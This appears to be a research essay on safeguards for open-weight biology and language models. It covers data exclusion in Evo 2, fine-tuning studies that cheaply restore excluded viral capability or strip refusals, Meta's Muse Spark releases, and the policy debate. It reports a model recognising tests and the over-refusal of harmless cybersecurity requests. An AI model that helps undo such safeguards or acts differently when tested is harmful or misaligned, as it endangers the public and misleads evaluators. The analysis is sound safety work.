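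Evo 2's predictions showed no correlation with measurements on proteins from human viruses. When Brixi and colleagues tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. Its predictions for bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of the best models of a similar type, but comparing it with other developers' models doesn't isolate how much the data exclusion reduced its performance.

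### Whether further training restores the ability

Brixi and colleagues warned from the start that further training might get around the exclusion. Two groups have since tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Both used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sequence:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of letters in the sequence and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at position $i$. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each letter equal probability scores 4, and one that is always certain and right scores 1.

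Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect people. On 12 viral genomes held out of the training, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the 3.73 scored by a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. Perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, on the genomes used in the fine-tuning, so the model had learned those genomes but little that carried over to new ones.

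They also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system, although that virus was not in its training data. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model ranked them correctly about 59% of the time. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance, while EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, is right about 80% of the time. Black and colleagues conclude that exclusion "raises the bar for misuse" but that people can get around it. They had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model processes at once, which may have weakened it, so their results could understate how much capability a better-equipped attacker would recover.

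Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depends on how closely related the viruses are. When the training data included other species from the same genus, perplexity on the missing species reached the level of harmless DNA within 50 steps, which took less than one GPU-hour. Recovery was much harder across genera within the same family. In one family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about a fifth, which was still short of the level of harmless DNA, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. A developer that excluded only the most dangerous species and kept their close relatives would therefore gain very little.

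The same group measured how well Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses. Further training raised the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, an older open protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. The training took 28.9 GPU-hours, or about $145 at $5 per GPU-hour. Undoing the safeguard is therefore cheap, but it gives an attacker roughly the same predictive ability as downloading ESM-2.

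Some of the ability may not need restoring. Wei and colleagues trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activations, without changing the model's weights. It scored 0.159 on the mutation test and 0.46 when predicting how deadly different influenza strains are to mice. These figures probably overstate Evo 2's knowledge of viruses, because the predictor was trained on real measurements and could have found useful patterns in almost any model's activations. The same method did more than half as well on both tests with Llama 3.1, a text model that wasn't trained on DNA sequences.

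Wei and colleagues see some value in data exclusion but argue against relying on it alone. They add that Evo 2's abilities remain limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes" even after their modifications. Neither group tested Evo 2's 40-billion-parameter version or ESM3-open.

Skill is becoming less of an obstacle too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that someone with no biology expertise used an AI coding agent to effectively undo Evo 2's data exclusion in a weekend.

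### How rare exclusion is

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are far from typical in having safeguards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, examined 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that only 3.2% had any documented safeguard against misuse. More than half of those with safeguards were general language models from leading companies, and only 1.4% of the rest of the database had any. An earlier report, Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), found safeguards in fewer than 3% of about 360 biology models.

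Epoch AI found that 35% of specialised biology models with safeguards filter their training data. Its percentages are consistent with a total of about 17 models with safeguards, so about six filter their data. About 23% of the models in its database, or some 275, have published weights. Even if all six were open, only about 2% of the database's open models would filter their data.

The true number could be a little higher. Epoch AI used a language model to read most of the papers and then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, but this check would not find safeguards the language model had missed. Many of the models also have no obvious need for data exclusion. Nearly half of the database consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and some of those could do little harm even if trained on viral data.

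The missing safeguards matter more in models that other developers build on. About a fifth of the models in the database are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and the most common starting point by far is ESM-2, with 58 models derived from it. ESM-2 is open and was trained on viral data, so anyone who wants such a protein model can already get one.

### Why exclusion was easier here

Biological databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude a whole branch of the tree of life by name. O'Brien and colleagues had no such labels for their text, so their keyword filter also caught many harmless documents. Hayes and colleagues could start from an official list of dangerous organisms and use standard software to find similar sequences, including unlabelled ones. This is probably the strongest reason. But the labels identify organisms, and developers want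 to exclude an ability. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises the possibility that models can learn the same ability from distant organisms, in which case restricting viral data may achieve little. The poor recovery across genera is mildly reassuring, but ESM3-open is still good with viral protein shapes.

Most users also seem able to do without the excluded data. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* gave cancer treatments and proteins that capture carbon as its examples of the model's uses. A press release is weak evidence of what customers want, but Epoch AI's data support the same conclusion. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch could identify, 38 (under 4%) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, although viral sequences are also available from other databases. For most users of the other models, a model that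 is bad at viruses but just as good at everything else would be adequate.

Biologists have worried about misuse for much longer than most software developers, and both teams cite voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in biological design. After Evo 1 came out, outside experts published concerns about the risks of such models, and the Evo team worked with them on Evo 2's exclusions and tests. Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, who helped build Evo 2, later helped Black and colleagues try to undo its safeguard, and Brixi gave the group technical assistance. It is hard to find a company making general language models that has given this much help to people attacking its safeguards.

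Still, nearly all of the field's models have no documented safeguard, even though the whole field shares this culture. Its norms seem to matter mainly for developers whose models are large and well known enough to attract scrutiny. Villalobos and Atanasov likewise found that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. The norms can also lead developers to put safeguards outside the weights, where they don't protect downloaded copies. Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the model card for a later open protein model, reports misuse tests before release and a screen for controlled pathogens and toxins on Biohub's own platform.

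Weaker commercial competition only partly explains why some developers of biology models exclude hazardous data. Universities produce the vast majority of the models Epoch AI counted, yet only six models excluded such data. If freedom from competition were enough, far more would have. One of the two best-known exclusions also came from a company, EvolutionaryScale. However, it released ESM3-open under a non-commercial licence and, as its *ESM3* announced, gave scientists in industry access to some of its models through a hosted service, so the model with excluded data wasn't its main commercial product. A company such as DeepSeek, which competes through its open models, has more to lose by excluding data from them.

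### The cost to vaccine and antiviral research

The strongest objection to exclusion is that it also removes knowledge that people need to stop viruses. Black and colleagues acknowledge that it may hold back work such as designing the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise, which is most urgent during an epidemic. No filter can block only the harmful use, because a vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would both want to predict which mutations let it escape immunity.

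Excluding this data probably does little harm to medicine at present, because specialised tools do this work better. EVEscape predicted immune escape much better than the fine-tuned Evo 2. Even the unfiltered version of ESM3-open did worse on the viral mutation tests than EVMutation, an older statistical method that doesn't use deep learning. But attackers can also use published tools like these. If general models overtake the specialised tools, exclusion will both hinder medicine more and protect the public more.

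A vaccine laboratory can also put the viral data back. If that takes about $145 and a weekend, the exclusion only slightly hinders both the laboratory and an attacker. A more durable safeguard would hinder both more.

A separate objection concerns gene therapy, which often uses harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Black and colleagues note that the ability to generate working viral genomes could help this research. Evo 2's rule excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, whether or not they cause disease. A narrower rule would keep the harmless ones in the training data, but keeping close relatives of dangerous viruses would make the exclusion easier to undo.

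## Release decisions at Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot in 2026

Evo 2 and ESM3-open could lose most of their knowledge of viruses and still keep most of their users. A company that removes knowledge from a general language model risks losing more users, because it promotes the model for its coding, reasoning and breadth of knowledge, and its competitors' models are free to download. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, published a smaller model derived from it in August, and published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark in October. Two of its strongest open competitors are the Chinese companies Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

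### A closed model that Meta rated "high risk"

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes chemical and biological tests of Muse Spark, the model that runs the company's assistant, Meta AI. Some tests measured skills that also have peaceful uses, such as scientific knowledge and fixing failed laboratory procedures. Others measured whether the model could get someone past the bottlenecks that usually stop an attacker. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute materially to an attack, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk" in this area. Under its policy on severe risks, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta could then deploy the model only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

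Meta made Muse Spark refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who repeatedly try to misuse it, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. Only the refusal behaviour can be released with the weights, so Meta approved the model only for use within Meta AI.

Meta also filtered the training data in some way. In a post about Muse Spark, Meta says that "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails" enabled the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons, so the filter probably covered some weapons-related text. But Muse Spark scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, close to the 88.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so it kept most of the knowledge this benchmark tests. A filter as thorough as the one in Deep Ignorance should have left a visible gap between the two models' scores, though the gap might have been smaller than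 in those experiments, which used much weaker models.

Meta employs people who know these methods well. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, lists Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue as contacts. Yue is also the contact for the April report. Both co-wrote the paper that introduced WMDP and RMU, with Li as first author, so Meta probably didn't leave out unlearning for lack of expertise. Their experience could easily have been a reason to omit it, since they had reported in that paper that RMU would not protect a model whose weights were public.

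Muse Spark's abilities were not unique, either. Meta ran the bottleneck tests on three open models, which it doesn't name. The best of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. So in April an attacker could already download a model that was roughly as useful on these measures. Meta still kept its own weights private, and risk may not have been the only reason. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

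### Muse Glimmer

In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. Meta distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, by training it on Muse Spark's outputs. Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify the model for almost any purpose.

Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* reproduces Meta's model card alongside compressed versions of the model. The card lists three safety measures taken during training:

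- fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour
- reinforcement learning that penalises breaches of policy and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests
- synthetic training data that teaches the model to handle personal information carefully

It does not mention filtering hazardous text, unlearning or tamper-resistant training. Its one sentence on the training data lists public sources, third parties and Meta's own products. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page for developers who use the model through NVIDIA, adds that the names and sizes of the datasets are undisclosed.

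Meta published Glimmer's scores on six biology and chemistry tests. The table compares them with the scores of Kimi K3, two open models similar in size to Glimmer, and Muse Spark as Meta tested it in April. VCT, HPCT and MBCT cover virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, respectively, and ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix laboratory protocols.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
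|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 88.4% | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| VCT | 49.7% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| HPCT | 55.7% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| MBCT | 54.4% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer has the highest WMDP-Bio score of the three smaller models. Guessing gets 25% on that test, so Glimmer kept

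$$\frac{86.5-25}{88.4-25}\approx 97\%$$

of Muse Spark's margin over guessing, with about 30 billion parameters. If Meta filtered Glimmer's data for biological hazards without saying so, the filter did very little to this score. Glimmer is much weaker than Muse Spark on VCT and MBCT, but a smaller model would be, and Qwen3.6-27B is weaker still on VCT.

Meta justified publishing Glimmer by the model's limited capabilities rather than by safeguards. According to the card that Unsloth reproduces, Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower". It found that Glimmer was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open models, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. OpenAI used the same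 marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, but Meta's version lacks OpenAI's test of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. By that argument, Meta had nothing to gain from removing hazardous knowledge, because Glimmer had already passed the assessment.

A biology filter would have been fairly easy to justify on other grounds. Glimmer's knowledge runs to 4 January 2026, about five months after O'Brien and colleagues published their method, so Meta was still adding data when the results were available. If Deep Ignorance is a fair guide, filtering would have added only a fraction of a percent to the computing. Meta would also have risked few customers, because none of the six intended uses on the model card (local agents, coding, tool use, reasoning over images and documents, generating synthetic data, and judging other models' outputs) needs virology. The most likely commercial loss is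 a slightly lower score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that includes biology. Meta might well care about a point or two, since it reports 83.5 for Glimmer and 85.7 for Gemma 4.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much bigger model, Muse Spark Open, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released in August as a closed model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) treats the two as essentially the same model.

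Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because open weights "carry their own considerations." According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), this training was meant to keep the model safe without the guardrails of Meta's own services. The announcement doesn't mention data filtering, unlearning or tamper resistance. Any filtering of Muse Spark 1.2's pretraining data would have carried over to the open model, and would be the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

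Extra post-training is a sensible answer to the loss of Meta's guardrails as long as nobody retrains the model. But Meta released the weights with tools for exactly that purpose. Users can fine-tune the model or apply reinforcement learning with PyTorch's TorchTitan, and the announcement encourages them to. Fine-tuning is also a cheap way to strip refusals, so the extra post-training may not last long. A user doesn't need a hosting company that might notice, either, since Meta got the model running on two Mac Studio desktops. (Fine-tuning it would take more hardware than that.)

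This release is in tension with the April rating, in which Meta found Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards. Someone who trains away the refusals has roughly that model, apart from any deeper changes from the extra post-training. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by what it could do after hostile fine-tuning. By that standard, the April version of Muse Spark would seem to fail on Meta's own assessment, although the two companies define "high" differently. Muse Spark 1.2 is newer and presumably at least as capable in biology.

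Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its current policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta didn't give its reasoning in the announcement but has promised a full evaluation report. The company may have tested the model after tampering and found it less dangerous than expected, counted refusals as a lasting safeguard, or decided that the release would add little risk beyond that of other open models.

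Meta clearly met its own standard for an open release without announcing a durable safeguard. If a company can release a model of this size that relies on refusals, it has little reason to pay for a more durable safeguard.

### What Kimi K3 and GLM change

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could download before Meta published Muse Spark Open, makes Meta's decision easier to understand. In Meta's tests, K3 scores higher than the April version of Muse Spark on WMDP-Bio, HPCT and MBCT and lower on the other three. The differences are mostly a few points, so the two models are about equally good at this kind of biology.

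Moonshot may have filtered its data, but K3 scored 89.1% on WMDP-Bio, so it evidently still contains most of the hazardous knowledge. Even if Meta had removed that knowledge perfectly from Muse Spark Open, an attacker would have downloaded K3 instead. Meta would have paid for the filter and accepted any damage to the model, perhaps without changing the overall risk.

Z.ai has an even longer record in the open market. The 2025 survey found no mention of safety-related data curation in the documents for its GLM-4.5 model. Its newer GLM-5.3 is ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open on coding. Riley reports that Kimi K3 leads Meta's comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, with 85. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also scored above Muse Spark Open's 76.4. Meta's model came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can find and use the right tools.

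These rankings matter because all of these developers are selling to programmers. In the experiments with removable modules, knowledge of cyberattacks overlapped heavily with coding ability, so removing that knowledge could make a model worse at coding. A developer nine points behind on a coding test is unlikely to take that risk voluntarily, and one nine points ahead also has reason to avoid it because it could lose its lead.

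Meta's results also show how commercial progress can reduce a safety margin. Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower", although the model scored about the same as its closed rivals (89.8%) on the cyber part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It was weaker at carrying out long attacks. It solved 65.4% of the challenges on one hacking benchmark, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the ten scenarios on a harder one. By October Meta was advertising Muse Spark Open for "long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning". A model that gets better at long programming jobs will probably get better at long attacks too, and no company will hold back programming ability to prevent that unless its competitors do the same.

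An open-weight model is much easier to sell with refusals than with hazardous knowledge removed. Muse Spark wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests in Meta's tests, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.4. If an open model did this, a security company could train the refusals away. If the model lacked the knowledge, the company would have to restore it or, more likely, choose another model. Refusals therefore lose an open developer few sales, but they also give little protection because people who want to misuse the model can remove them too.

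### Who pays and who gains

A simple model helps to separate the parts of the problem. A company that cares only about its own finances would add a durable safeguard if

$$L + R + qV > C + S$$

The terms are:

- $C$, the cost of building and testing the safeguard, including delays
- $S$, the profit lost when customers choose a more capable or more convenient model
- $L$, the expected legal liability that the safeguard avoids
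- $R$, the value of a better reputation
- $V$, the profit from releasing the model, and $q$, how much the safeguard raises the chance that the company can release it

The benefit to everyone else is

$$(1-\sigma)H$$

where $H$ is the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent if no other model could help the attacker, and $\sigma$ is the share of that harm that attackers could still do with somebody else's model. $H$ affects the company's decision only through $L$ and $R$.

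In an invented example, $H$ is $100 million, $C+S$ is $3 million, $L+R$ is $1 million, and $q$ is zero because the company would release the model either way. With no rival model available, the safeguard would cost $3 million and prevent $100 million of harm. The company would still lose $2 million by adding it, so it wouldn't, which is a common problem when a business bears the whole cost of protecting strangers.

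Competing open models weaken a company's reason to add a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $3 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if attackers had no other model to use. If they could do 98% of that harm with another open model, the safeguard would prevent only $2 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Even a company that cared about the public as much as itself would then be right to leave it out. But if five companies had equally good models and all added the safeguard, together they would spend $15 million and prevent $100 million of harm. Most of that benefit comes only when the last company joins, so each has a reason to wait for the others. All five can therefore be sincere when they say that adding a safeguard on their own would achieve nothing.

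The model's figures are made up, but its structure fits Meta's position in 2026 quite well. It may overstate the effect of rivals, because AI models are not perfect substitutes, and an attacker may have access to only one or lack the skill to choose well. It also treats the safeguard as permanent. The fine-tuning attack on Deep Ignorance's filtered models would cost roughly $300 to $1,200 if scaled to Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters with the same number of training tokens. An attacker who already has suitable data and hardware could easily afford that, so the true value of $H$ is lower for today's methods than it would be for a permanent safeguard.

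Biology and cybersecurity also differ in $S$. Removing some virology from a coding model would probably lose few sales, but removing cyber knowledge could lose the developer its main market. If commercial damage were the whole explanation, we would expect companies like Meta to filter biology heavily and leave cybersecurity alone. We see no sign of heavy biology filtering in Glimmer's WMDP-Bio score, which suggests that the company's small benefit from filtering matters as well as the large loss of sales.

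### What could make a lasting safeguard worth paying for

The legal liability that Tamirisa and colleagues describe could give developers the motive they lack to add safeguards. But a victim would have to connect the attack to the model, which is hard with open weights because the developer has no logs of what people did and many modified copies will be in circulation. A developer can also restrict use in its licence. Riley notes that the licence for Muse Spark Open bans military and critical infrastructure uses. That clause won't stop a terrorist, but it may help Meta argue that it did not permit the attack.

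European law gives developers of very capable models a clearer reason to care about safeguards. TechCentral.ie reports that the AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, but a model that poses systemic risk must meet all of them whatever its licence. The European Commission can require assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company of Meta's size, such a fine would far exceed the cost of a filter. Whether this rewards durable safeguards depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate, because companies will use refusals if those are enough.

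Developers also compete for reputation on the safety results that people look at. Meta advertises strong refusals. Its April report lists scores on a test of hazardous biology requests of 98.0% for Muse Spark, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran those tests on the deployed system, so the scores partly reflect guardrails outside the weights. Buyers can understand scores like these, but there is no equally familiar score for how much fine-tuning a model withstands, and a company that published one would be publicizing the point at which its safeguard fails.

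A company would have the strongest commercial reason to invest in a durable safeguard if it couldn't publish the model without one, which is the case the $qV$ term covers. If Meta had decided in April that it could publish Muse Spark only after removing its hazardous biology knowledge, the safeguard would have been worth six months of open release. That could be worth a lot to a company that wants developers to build on its models. Meta also expects to earn something directly from the release, since it requires a separate agreement from any host that sells Muse Spark Open as a service and has more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months.

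That motive depends on how a company tests its models before release. If it tests what hostile fine-tuning can achieve, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, a filter that limited the results might one day decide whether the company can publish a model. If it tests only the model as released, training the model to refuse will improve its score just as much and cost much less. The motive also disappears when a company would rather sell access than publish. Around the time of Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it proprietary. A safeguard that made Muse Wonder safe to publish would have little value to Meta if it wanted to keep the model proprietary anyway.

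### The argument over what developers owe

In July 2026, there were reports that American officials might bar US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 70 companies initially signed. Over 200 organisations have now signed it, including Meta and OpenAI.

The letter makes a serious case for open models, which let a university or small business use advanced AI without training its own and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Defenders also need models as good as the ones attackers use, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its forensic work. The signatories concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that closed models can also fail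 or leak, and that openness lets many more people find weaknesses and build safeguards.

The work of O'Brien and colleagues, Che and colleagues and the TamperBench team is direct evidence for that last point, because all of it depended on having models they were allowed to take apart. But finding weaknesses in a safeguard doesn't fix them in copies people have already downloaded. The letter names none of the methods for removing knowledge, and refers to protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for software bugs, but for a biological weapon it would mean waiting until after an attack to add protections.

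An organisation can sign the letter without being hostile to safeguards. EleutherAI signed it and helped to build the best-tested filter. The signatories also ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. A well-made hazardous-text classifier would qualify. If a public body paid for one and kept it secure, $C$ would fall for every developer, although a company would still have to accept $S$. People who want more investment in safeguards, such as the RAND team that included them among its nine interventions, have an easier case to make to companies that have already asked for shared tools.

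Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied in a statement on the company's website. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business, and he denied that it had ever advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities.

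Amodei disagrees with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. Most of the letter's examples come from software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw in hours, so Amodei could be right about biology and the letter right about software. Amodei thinks testing should settle the disagreement, and mentions modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising way to make open models safer.

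Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors faced more requirements. Many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, cloud computing and software that people use to run open models. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, and a rule requiring the same tests for open and closed models would burden Anthropic too.

Mandatory testing would do more for durable safeguards than any other proposal in the debate, provided that testers can modify the model first. A company whose model failed after fine-tuning would then need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and $q$ would rise from almost nothing to a level that justifies the expense. Testing only the unmodified model would mainly encourage better refusals. Amodei doesn't specify in his statement which kind of testing he means for open models. Testers would also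 have to watch for models that recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark did so more often than any other model it had seen, although Meta found that this affected behaviour in only 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

Amodei acknowledges that testing would also have to be international. A rule that applied to Meta but not to Moonshot or Z.ai would leave $\sigma$ high. He thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because it faces that risk too.

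Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations running open models that they may have to supply the safety controls a provider would otherwise handle. Their joint guidance, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, recommends checking cryptographic signatures to confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer published, then adding input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Meta's model card for Glimmer similarly recommends deploying the model with additional guardrails.

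This advice suits a bank, whose staff know what the model is for and can update a filter much faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute the weights. The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance, a change that a business might otherwise miss. But the people who most need to be kept from weapons knowledge can also run the model themselves, and they won't install a filter. A bank's controls don't affect their copies, so only the developer can keep the knowledge out of them, by removing it before releasing the weights.
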